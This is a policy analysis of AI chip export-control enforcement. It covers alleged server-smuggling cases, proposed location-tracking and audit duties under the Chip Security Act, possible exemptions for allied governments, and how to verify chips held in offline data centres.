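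Meanwhile, Aperia was reselling servers. Police allege that two other firms obtained 917 of them in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, or about one sale a week averaging 22 servers (EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026)). Aperia's sales records would have contradicted its forms, but a server maker that had only the forms could not have known this without a visit.

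Singapore has charged five people and six companies. The Aperia companies deny the charges, and their chief executive has indicated that he is not guilty. The alleged crime is deceiving the suppliers, since Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prosecutors can win without showing where the servers ended up, so a conviction would not prove that the servers reached China.

### How soon each duty would have worked

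No law required any of the three checks compared below when these events took place. The estimates assume that a designer's chips must send a signed reply showing their rough location within 90 days of delivery and regularly afterwards. They also assume that the operator must confirm receipt within 30 days, and that an auditor chosen by BIS must visit within six months and switch on some machines.

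| Case | Designer's location check | Operator's confirmation | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Likely in 2024, when the first servers stayed silent | No, because Company-1 would have lied | Likely by the end of 2024 |
| Megaspeed, if it diverted chips | Possibly by the end of 2024 | Doubtful, unless a landlord contradicted it | Possibly by the end of 2024, with a repeat visit |
| Thailand–Malaysia | Unlikely, because the chips were old and bought in America | No, because there was no declared operator | No, because there was no declared site |
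| Singapore | Only if the servers went to China or stayed switched off | No, because Aperia would have repeated its claim | Likely by mid-2024 |

Requiring operators to report would have helped least in these cases, because the supposed operator was usually a suspect. In the Super Micro and Singapore cases, the buyers allegedly named themselves as the operators, so there was no honest data centre that could deny receiving the chips.

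Requiring the chip designer to report missed signals could have worked early in the Super Micro case, but only if the deadline for a server's first signal ran from delivery. Otherwise, a server that was never switched on would never have missed one. Honest operators also leave servers in boxes while they wait for power, so a missed signal alone would not prove much, and BIS would have to send someone to check. If the report and inspection had stopped Company-1's orders by the end of 2024, the $510 million rush the following spring would not have happened.

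A rough timing check on the Singapore servers could not distinguish Singapore from Johor, and the 2026 wording of the Chip Security Act would not require a report about a server that had only moved to Malaysia. An auditor would have gone to the place where Aperia said it would use the servers and counted them. If the count had exposed the scheme by mid-2024, that would have been about eight months before the raids.

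In the Florida case, the most promising check is at the sale, where a supplier could have refused an order from a buyer with no data centre. BIS could also have noticed the buyer in a registry of chips and their owners, but only if the registry included sales inside the United States.

### Schemes that nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample because they include only schemes that somebody noticed. If Epoch's central assumption is right, investigators and journalists find only about a quarter of diverted chips. The rest may have travelled differently.

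Suppose that eight of ten known schemes used shell buyers and two ran through working data centres. If investigators find 40 per cent of shell-buyer schemes but only 5 per cent of data-centre schemes, there are really 20 of the first kind and 40 of the second. Most smuggling would then go through working data centres, even though most known cases do not, and checks designed around shell buyers would miss it. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but a working data centre seems a better hiding place than a rented warehouse because an inspector would find real servers running there.

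Smugglers also adapt to the checks they expect. The Super Micro defendants allegedly built replicas because they expected auditors to count boxes and read stickers. If the law had required a signed reply from each server, they might have switched the real servers on in South-East Asia for a week before shipping them, and only repeated checks would have caught that.

The cases also provide very little evidence about who should report how chips are used, as opposed to where they are. Prosecutors had few reasons to pursue operators for renting chips to Chinese companies while that was mostly legal. A customer that hid its Chinese owner from an honest operator would not appear in any of these indictments.

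## Whether allied governments should be exempt

In the known smuggling cases, prosecutors have not accused any allied government of diverting chips. A defence ministry also has good reasons not to tell even a friendly foreign agency exactly what computers it has and where they are. An exemption for allied governments therefore sounds reasonable, but nobody seems to have published a draft of one.

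### Who has come closest to proposing it

Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, comes closest to proposing an exemption. The bill, which Jim Banks and five other senators introduced in 2026, is mainly about licences for chips going to China and other countries of concern. It would also let "trusted United States persons" send covered chips to most of the world without a licence, as long as they kept ownership and control of them. Its last paragraph directs the Commerce Department to "consider options for securely expanding the license exemption program" to "certain allied countries".

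The paragraph would only require Commerce to consider an exemption, and the exemption would be from licensing rather than tracking. Under the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act, an exported chip would need a security mechanism whether or not its export required a licence. The paragraph also leaves open whether the exemption would cover allied governments, allied companies or anyone with chips in an allied country.

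A company with trusted status would still have to secure its sites, vet its customers and undergo a yearly audit or attestation. Entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10 per cent of it. It also could not put most of its computing power outside the United States. Commerce would have to rewrite that condition for allies, since few Polish companies would want to keep most of their chips in America.

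Industry opponents of the bill have objected to the whole mandate. A coalition of technology trade groups, including CCIA, wanted a technical review before Congress imposed any new requirement.

Huizenga's draft of 28 June does not expressly exempt allies, though it would let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by party. According to Eastland, the bill had changed very little by 4 December, after the negotiations in which the White House typically lobbies for final changes. A new clause on allies is therefore unlikely, but Congress had not released the final text by that date, so this could not be confirmed.

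### Three kinds of chip in one country

Suppose Poland's defence ministry buys 50 servers and runs them on a military base with its own staff. The ministry is the owner, the operator and the end user. Somebody inside the ministry would have to steal the servers to divert them.

A cloud company in Warsaw owns another 200 servers and runs them for the ministry under contract, in a hall where it also serves banks and start-ups. The ministry is the end user for now, but the company could reassign the servers to another customer when the contract ends, or sooner if nobody is checking.

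In this example, the other 10,000 servers in Poland have no link to the government beyond being in its territory. An exemption for all chips in Poland would cover 10,250 servers, while one limited to chips that the ministry owns and runs would cover 50, or about 0.5 per cent.

State ownership can make it hard to tell government users from commercial ones. Hoefer (2025) pointed to deals between American technology companies and the sovereign funds of Gulf states to build AI data centres. A data centre that belongs to a sovereign fund is government property in a sense, but it may rent chips to anyone who pays. An exemption would be safer if it depended on who runs the chips and for whom, rather than on who owns the data centre.

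### Secret sites

The best argument for an exemption is that a list of an ally's chips would show where its defence and intelligence agencies do their computing. Hoefer warned that tracking could expose sensitive locations. The greater risk comes from the record that Commerce could keep of every exported chip's location and current end user, because someone who broke into it would learn about every ally's sites at once. The location check is less of a risk because it gives only a rough distance.

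The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was describing an earlier version of the bill when it gave an assurance that companies would notify the government only after confirming a diversion. Under the June draft, Commerce could require a report whenever a check failed, so an intelligence agency might have to explain why some of its servers had stopped responding.

However, an exemption would hide less than it seems to, because exporters already file shipping details with the US government. Washington would know that 50 servers had gone to the Polish ministry, but not whether the ministry had since moved them to another base or scrapped half of them. Those later changes can be sensitive, but BIS needs to know only whether any of the chips have left the ministry's possession.

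### Laws that keep data at home

Some countries have data-localization laws, which require certain data to stay inside their borders. If such a law covers an operator's customer list, the operator could not send the list to BIS without breaking the law. The June draft would require Commerce, when it proposes its regulations, to clarify how they apply in countries with data-localization or privacy laws, and to provide flexibility where those laws call for a "novel or flexible" approach.

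The rules could be flexible without exempting allied governments. Whether there is a conflict depends on what the operator would have to send. A customer's name may well be protected, but a machine's serial number is much less likely to be, unless the machine is in a secret facility. The trusted computer that times the chips' replies could also be in Warsaw, run by a Polish agency. If only 897 of 900 chips answer, the agency could report the three missing chips to BIS by serial number and keep the other records and all the customers' names in Poland.

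Some governments might refuse to send even that, and a classified site might not allow a timed signal. Most commercial data centres do not have that problem, so data-localization law is a weak reason to exempt a whole country.

### Whether buyers would leave

Industry groups also argue that allies will buy elsewhere. TechNet, a trade association, warns that governments may build their own computing capacity and exclude US suppliers if they see American rules as a threat to their digital sovereignty. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, cites countries that are replacing American software with open-source alternatives or banning some of it from government use. ITI calls the allies' worries about US technology "unfounded", but they could still affect what allies buy. ITI also expects Chinese firms to market their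 products as free of tracking.

ITI objects in particular to a mention of "workload verification methods" in the version of the bill current in March 2026. These would check what a chip is doing, which is much more intrusive than checking where it is. An ally could reasonably accept a count of its servers but refuse to tell Washington what its intelligence service runs on them.

CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to benefit because buyers may see their products as less burdened by politics, even if the chips are no better. This is plausible for a government that cares more about independence than performance, but less so for a company that needs the fastest chips it can get. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term. None of these groups estimates how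 many sales would be lost because of tracking.

If they are right, exempting only governments would keep some of the customers most likely to leave, but it would not help private buyers in the same countries, who make up most of the market.

### The route through friendly countries

Smuggled chips usually pass through countries friendly to the United States, because those are the countries that can buy them. In the Super Micro case, many of the servers allegedly went to the company's site in Taiwan before they reached the buyer accused of sending them to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies, after the United States tightened its controls on China. Much of that trade served Chinese companies that rented the chips remotely,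 and some of it was probably diversion.

An exemption for a whole country would also attract smugglers who now go elsewhere. A smuggler would gain from rerouting a server through an exempt country if

$$r < qL$$

where $r$ is the extra cost of the route, $q$ is the chance that tracking would expose the diversion, and $L$ is what the smuggler would lose if it did. If $q$ is 30 per cent and $L$ is the $250,000 price of the server, the exemption is worth up to $75,000 a server, or $7.5 million on an order of 100. Registering a company in Warsaw and renting a warehouse costs far less than that.

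By the same sum, an exemption for a ministry's own chips is less dangerous, because a smuggler would have to corrupt the people who guard a military base, which would make $r$ much higher. The risk from exempting the contractor's 200 servers is in between. A smuggler could bid for government work, or claim to have won some, much as the Singapore defendants allegedly claimed to be the end users of servers they were reselling.

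Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) November 2026 rule limits renting computing power to Chinese companies even from data centres in allied countries. Under the rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from them or downgrading their status in the export control system. If Congress wrote a list of exempt countries into law, Commerce would find it much harder to remove one that had become a smuggling route.

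### Who counts as an ally

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule tried to sort countries into three groups by how far the United States trusted them with AI chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under a US arms embargo formed a separate group. Most of the world was in the middle group, which faced limits on how many chips it could buy.

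Some formal allies were in the middle group too. Poland and the Baltic states belong to NATO and border Russia or its ally Belarus, and CSIS expected them to feel slighted, "bitterly so". Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States, was in the top group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule amid protests from industry and US partners and allies. The episode shows that a list of favoured countries can provoke protests, but because BIS never enforced the tiers, it provides no evidence on whether those countries would have kept their chips secure.

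Which countries count as allies depends on the definition. The AI OVERWATCH Act would include every country in Country Group A of the export regulations, which consists of members of several arms-control arrangements and some other partners. To decide which chip designers can be "authorized" under the November rule, BIS used a narrower set, made up of the countries in the group's columns A:1 and A:5 plus Taiwan. Holland & Knight notes that this leaves out designers based in Israel.

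| Country | Top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule | Country Group A | Groups A:1 and A:5, plus Taiwan | Defence treaty with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | No | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | No | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thailand | No | No | No | Yes |

Singapore counts as an ally under the AI OVERWATCH Act and Thailand under the treaty test, yet BIS now requires licences for both because of the risk of diversion. No list of countries can resolve this conflict, because diplomats and export officials judge different things. A country can be a dependable military partner and still have many shell companies that could divert chips.

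Exempting named agencies would work better than exempting whole countries. BIS already does something similar for the United Arab Emirates. The November rule requires a licence there but, according to Holland & Knight, exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS could likewise approve Poland's defence ministry without approving the whole country. It could also exempt a contractor's servers, identified by serial number, but only while they served the ministry alone.

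A public list of agencies would reveal which ones own large computers. BIS could keep the list confidential and confirm to an exporter that a buyer was on it.

### Assurances between governments

Even a named allied agency need not be fully exempt. Under a full exemption, BIS would not find out if 20 of a ministry's 50 servers disappeared. The rules could instead require the ally to account for the chips but let it do so in another way.

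One substitute is a written assurance from one government to another. The ministry would count its servers every year, certify that it still had them all, and promise to tell the US government if any went missing. Allies accept similar terms when they buy American weapons. They agree not to pass the weapons on without US consent, and for some sensitive items, such as Stinger missiles, American officials check serial numbers in the buyer's stores. An ally that accepts those checks would find it hard to argue that a count of its servers violates its sovereignty.

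The June draft already seems to let Commerce accept attestations from an allied ministry without Congress writing an exemption. The mechanisms it allows include periodic attestations from an entity that Commerce considers reliable, and it does not limit "entity" to companies.

The assurance should also cover disposal. When the ministry replaces its servers after a few years, a contractor will take away the old ones, which may still be worth smuggling. Once they leave the base, there is no military secret left to protect, so the ministry could give BIS their serial numbers, and the ordinary duty would apply to whoever got the servers next.

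### Reporting to the ally's own regulator

For chips that a contractor runs, or that are merely located in an allied country, the operator could report to its own government, which would pass on only what BIS needed. Malaysia may be moving towards requiring operators to report to its government. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

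Those two figures can be checked against each other. If a site has imported 1,000 eight-chip servers and each draws about 10 kilowatts, the site should need about 10 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If it never draws more than 4 megawatts, it can't be running more than 400 of them at full load. The others may be idle or still in their boxes, but a Malaysian inspector could visit the next day to find out, without needing US permission.

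A local regulator has the legal powers that BIS lacks abroad, and local data law is less likely to restrict it. But it may not want to embarrass a big investor, and it may not see enforcing American export rules as its job. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' export controls. Oversight of shipments that cross several borders would also be split among several regulators, each with only part of the information.

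An agreement with the ally could deal with most of this. The regulator would give BIS the serial number of any missing chip within, say, 14 days, and let American officials join a few inspections chosen at random. BIS could compare these serial numbers from every country with its own export records. If a regulator reported no missing chips for years while servers from its country were repeatedly found in China, BIS could again require operators to report to it directly.

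### Larger shipments in return for tracking

Some researchers think partners should want tracking because it could get them more chips. Brass and Aarne argue in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* that better technology against diversion could help trade by reducing the need for controls on whole countries. If BIS can tell which data centres in Malaysia are diverting chips, it has less reason to restrict the others.

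*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposed changing the part of the AI Diffusion Rule that let a buyer get roughly 1,700 chips a year without a licence. The limit would have been lower for ordinary chips, and the rest of the 1,700 would have needed a "High Security" certificate, which might require location verification. If the lower limit had been 500, for example, certification would have let a buyer get another 1,200 chips, or 150 servers costing about $37.5 million. Checking those chips' locations would cost $15,000 a year at the highest estimate for the timing network.

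Buyers might not have seen this as a reward, since the proposal would mostly have given back, with conditions, what the existing rule already allowed. The offer is more attractive now in countries such as Malaysia, where most buyers need a licence for every shipment and tracking the chips could speed up approval. Germany, which was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule and is not on the November list, would gain little from it.

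The June draft would require Commerce's first report to Congress to include any recommendations for loosening controls on the countries that can receive chips with security mechanisms, but it would not guarantee anyone a larger shipment. Partners that want larger shipments in return for tracking would have to press for them during the 210 days Commerce has to write the report. Asking for a full exemption as well would weaken their case, because BIS would have no tracking data on which to base a larger allowance.

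## How to treat data centres that are offline

Offering a country more chips in return for tracking works only if the chips can reply to a landmark server, which times their replies. Chips in an offline data centre cannot do this because their servers have no outside network connection, or only an intermittent one.

### Why sites are offline, and how many there are

Most offline sites are disconnected for security. Attackers cannot reach them over the internet, so armies, intelligence agencies and some companies keep their most sensitive computers on isolated, or "air-gapped", networks. Other sites, such as mines and ships, are remote and may have a satellite link that works for only part of the day.

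Many sites are less isolated than they seem. In a typical computing cluster, the working servers are on a private network that users reach through one gateway machine. A landmark server cannot contact the chips directly, but the operator could let the gateway relay their signed replies. Each millisecond of delay the gateway adds would loosen the limit on the chip's distance by 100 kilometres, so a slow gateway would make the check less precise but still useful.

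A satellite link can make it impossible to locate a chip by timing its reply to a landmark server. A signal that goes out and back through a satellite in geostationary orbit takes at least 480 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 48,000 kilometres of the server. That is more than the distance around the Earth, so the reply would prove that the chip was switched on but not where it was.

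Nobody seems to have published a count of exported AI chips in offline sites. TechNet says that data centres "frequently" operate in secure or air-gapped environments, but gives no figures. The share is probably small, since cloud companies that rent out chips need a connection so that customers can log in, but it probably includes many of the most sensitive chips.

An offline data centre can still pose a risk, because customers can bring their data in person. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese AI companies were getting round US chip controls by flying suitcases of hard drives abroad.

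### An objection to network checks only

TechNet argues that continuous location checks depend on a network connection, which high-security sites often lack by design. None of the trade associations that raised this objection in July 2025, including TechNet, asked to exempt offline sites, and no public draft of the Chip Security Act exempts them.

The associations are right that a network check cannot work at offline sites, but the bill also accepts audits and written attestations. The CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* makes this point about audits. Huizenga's draft of 15 July 2025 listed both, six days before the associations complained. On 4 December 2026 Eastland described the version heading into the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", which suggests the alternatives survived the negotiations.

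### Why silence is hard to interpret

If Commerce required network checks at every site, and a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, an offline site that had diverted no chips would fail every check and trigger a report each time.

In the earlier example of 100,000 servers abroad, 50 of them in China, BIS received about 1,050 reports a month. If 2,000 of the legitimate servers were offline, it would receive about 3,030, and only one in 61 would concern a real diversion. Waiting for a second failure would screen out most reports caused by power cuts and network faults, but none of those about offline servers. Huizenga's June draft would require Commerce to allow reasonable time to repair a mechanism, but that would not help because the offline servers' mechanisms are not broken.

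A blanket exemption for offline data centres would remove those 2,000 false reports, and probably the 50 real ones too. A server in an air-gapped bunker, a server still in its box and a smuggled server in Shenzhen all fail to respond to a landmark server, so the lack of a response doesn't distinguish between them. If any operator could exempt itself by declaring that it is offline, a smuggler could make the same declaration without doing the work of real isolation, which requires staff to carry data in by hand.

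Offline sites therefore need some other check.

### On-site audits

An audit can show that particular chips were in a particular building on a particular day. BIS or an accredited auditor could carry it out. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator send its records before the visit, along with the names and credentials of everyone who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors would then check a random sample of chips, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and report any discrepancies.

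Even without a reliable list, an inspector can check whether a site has enough room and power for the chips it should have. If it should have thousands and the building has room or power for only a few hundred, most of them must be somewhere else.

Audits are expensive and intrusive, and they leave months between visits. Network checks can cover that gap at a connected site, but nothing covers it at an offline one, so an operator that knew the date of the next audit could lend its servers out until then. Rehman's complaint that the Act does not require surprise inspections therefore matters most for offline sites.

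### How many chips to check

An auditor does not have to check every chip. If a share $m$ of the chips is missing and the auditor looks for $n$ of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

$$P = 1 - (1 - m)^n$$

With 5 per cent missing, 59 checks give

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, an auditor who checks 59 serial numbers has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The sample size is the same for 10,000 chips or a million, because the formula assumes only that the stock is much larger than the sample. A small site needs fewer checks, but they cover a larger share of its chips. With five missing out of 100, the auditor would have to check 45.

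The serial numbers used to audit an offline data centre have to come from the exporter or the chip designer. An operator that has sold 500 chips will leave them off its own inventory, and even a perfect sample from that inventory will not reveal that they are missing. The auditor also has to choose the sample on the spot, so that the operator cannot move the right chips into place beforehand.

How the auditor draws the sample also matters. Smugglers usually take whole servers, each with eight chips. An auditor who picks eight servers from the list and checks every chip in them has checked 64 chips but made only eight independent choices. If 5 per cent of the servers are gone, the auditor has about a 34 per cent chance of noticing.

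At a site with 10,000 chips, 5 per cent is 500 chips, worth about $15.6 million at the price of the Johor server. An operator that sold only 1 per cent would have a better than even chance of getting past 59 checks. The auditor would need 299 checks to catch that operator 95 per cent of the time.

### Why a good replica defeats a label check

The formula also assumes that the auditor can tell when a chip is missing. If $q$ is the chance that a check exposes a missing chip, the formula becomes

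$$P = 1 - (1 - mq)^n$$

An empty slot is obvious, so $q$ is 1. If the slot holds a convincing replica with the right serial number on its label, and the auditor only reads labels, $q$ is zero. Then $P$ is also zero, even if the auditor reads all 10,000 labels. The Super Micro defendants allegedly relied on this when they filled a warehouse with dummies.

If the auditor notices half of the replicas, 59 checks have a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Verifying the chips' identity through a signed reply is better.

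An auditor could check the chips without the internet by connecting a laptop loaded with the designer's certificates to the site's internal network and sending each chip a random number to sign. The laptop could check every running chip in the building, so the auditor would not need to sample. Timing the replies would also show whether they came from inside the building or over a hidden link to China, which would add at least 26 milliseconds.

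Many operators of secure sites would reasonably refuse to connect an outside auditor's laptop to an isolated network. They could instead unplug the servers the auditor chose and test them one at a time in a separate room. This would be slower, and the auditor would have to go back to checking only a sample of the servers.

### Written attestations

The operator or its parent company signs a written attestation of the chip count, and nobody else inspects the chips. The attestation therefore proves only that a named organisation has vouched for the count. That is often good enough from a large American cloud company, which has much to lose by lying, but it provides little assurance if the firm is new and has no assets.

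Huizenga's June 2026 draft added control of repair and disposal to the conditions for signing. This is useful for offline sites, where there would be no missed signal to show that a server sent for repair had never come back.

The files that Nvidia's monitoring software saves in offline mode could provide some supporting evidence. But according to Nvidia, they are in CSV or JSON format, which is plain text that anybody can edit, so the files alone are no more trustworthy than the company that sends them.

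BIS could make reports from offline data centres more trustworthy by sending the operator a fresh random number and asking for a file in which every chip has signed it. This would show that the operator can still reach the chips, but not where they are, because a dishonest operator could forward the number to Shenzhen and have the chips sign it there. A short deadline would not help much, since forwarding a number takes seconds.

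### Cameras and video walkthroughs

An auditor can use video to see what is in a building without visiting. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions, and BIS or an accredited auditor could run either. In one, fixed cameras watch the racks. In the other, the operator's staff carry a camera around while the auditor tells them where to go and which servers to open.

Arms control inspectors have used fixed cameras before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and UN inspectors in Iraq put remote-controlled cameras on missile-engine test stands.

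The newer danger is video that AI fakes in real time. Avellar and Grunewald would counter it with unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code the auditor has just invented. They would also place each fixed camera in view of another and give every camera its own secret key to prove its identity. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, and although Avellar and Grunewald found an off-the-shelf model that looked suitable, they could not confirm that it stamps its footage with the time and place.

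Auditing an offline data centre by live video requires a connection. The operator could keep the air gap intact by giving the cameras their own line, separate from the servers. A company that isolates its servers to protect trade secrets might accept that, but a military site that doesn't let visitors bring in phones will not. It is also hard to tell a replica from a real chip on video, unless the auditor can watch the chip sign a number on screen.

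Even thorough audits and camera monitoring of declared offline sites will not reveal undeclared ones, so BIS would still need shipping records and tip-offs. The IAEA's early inspections similarly concentrated on particular facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Short-notice returns

BIS could inspect a sample of the chips without visiting the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald describe a proposal in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. In the meantime, BIS could lend the operator replacements from a reserve stock. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

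Returning a chip to the embassy is good evidence that the operator still controls it, and requires neither a network connection nor access to the building. Embassy staff can also detect replicas if they are able to put the chip in a test server and request a signature. Avellar and Grunewald expect that staff will need secure storage and training to spot swapped labels and fakes, and suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

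The evidence about location is weaker. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler could fetch a chip from Shenzhen and post it from Johor within two days. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier to prevent shipment from the wrong place, but the smuggler could hand the parcel to the courier after landing. A 24-hour deadline would make this harder, and so would repeated requests, since the buyer in Shenzhen would have to keep taking servers apart.

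Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the repairs that data centres already make. That is true across a country with a million chips, where 59 more removals a year would hardly matter, but not at a single site. A site with 1,000 chips normally replaces only a handful a year. BIS would have to recall nearly 60 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a 5 per cent gap, and each removal could interrupt a server with seven other chips in it. Returns are therefore better for spot checks across all the offline sites in a country than for auditing one of them.

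### Exemption, substitution or prior approval

Commerce could excuse offline sites from checks, let them choose a substitute, or make them get approval before the chips arrive.

| Approach | What an honest offline site has to do | What a smuggler gains by claiming to be offline |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Declare that it is offline | Freedom from all checks |
| Substitute, without approval | Pass an audit or another accepted check | Time, until the first check is due |
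| Substitute, with prior approval | Explain why it is offline, register the site and serial numbers, then pass the checks | Very little, if someone inspects the site before delivery |

Prior approval is the best of these for large orders. The second approach may give a smuggler enough time, because a shell company can take delivery, claim to be offline and disappear months before its first audit. With prior approval, BIS would know which chips won't report, and could treat any other chip that fails to report as suspicious.

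Approving offline status would also give BIS another check at no extra cost. A chip with that status should never connect to the internet, so if one enrolled in Nvidia's monitoring service or responded to a landmark server, either the operator had changed its plans without telling BIS or somebody else had the chip.

Requiring approval for offline data centres would add delay and paperwork, which would be hardest on small buyers such as universities. BIS could reduce this burden by approving an operator once for several shipments. In Malaysia and the other countries where most buyers now need a licence, it could deal with offline use in the licence application. Approval should expire after a year or two and cover only the listed serial numbers, so that an operator could not use one genuine offline site to justify approval for every chip it buys.

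Sites with intermittent connections need less special treatment than sites that are always offline. A ship that reaches port every six weeks could run its network check there, and BIS could set the deadline to match. A theft could go unnoticed for longer if the interval is longer, but six weeks is still much better than the year between annual audits.

Commerce could probably do all this under the flexibility in Huizenga's June draft, which already places audits at the end user's "approved destination". Honest operators would not need a clause exempting offline sites.

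### An ally's secret site

Suppose Poland's defence ministry puts its 50 servers, containing 400 chips, in an air-gapped bunker and will not tell the US government where it is. The ministry will not admit a foreign auditor or install cameras, and its security rules may forbid equipment that has handled secret data from leaving the building. That leaves only a written attestation, which is the weakest check.

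But the ministry has to protect only the site and the work done there. It could let an American inspector test the 400 chips at an ordinary depot before it takes them to the bunker. When the chips are retired, it could return them to the depot or destroy them in front of a witness. BIS would then have good evidence about the chips at the start and end of their use, and would rely on the ministry's word only for the years in between.

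Poland could strengthen that assurance with its own inspectors. Each year, a team with security clearance from an agency outside the defence ministry could enter the bunker and collect signatures from 55 randomly chosen chips. This would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss if 20 of the 400 chips were missing. The team would tell BIS only whether the site had passed and the serial numbers of any missing chips.

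This would make theft by a corrupt officer or contractor much riskier, though it would not expose a Polish government that had decided to deceive the United States. Theft is the more likely problem, because Poland has its own reasons to keep its military computers out of Chinese hands.

The government itself should apply for offline status. A company in Warsaw that says it is holding servers for a secret customer may be telling the truth, but a smuggler would have good reason to make the same claim. BIS should withhold offline status until the ministry confirms, through official channels, that the servers are for its own use.
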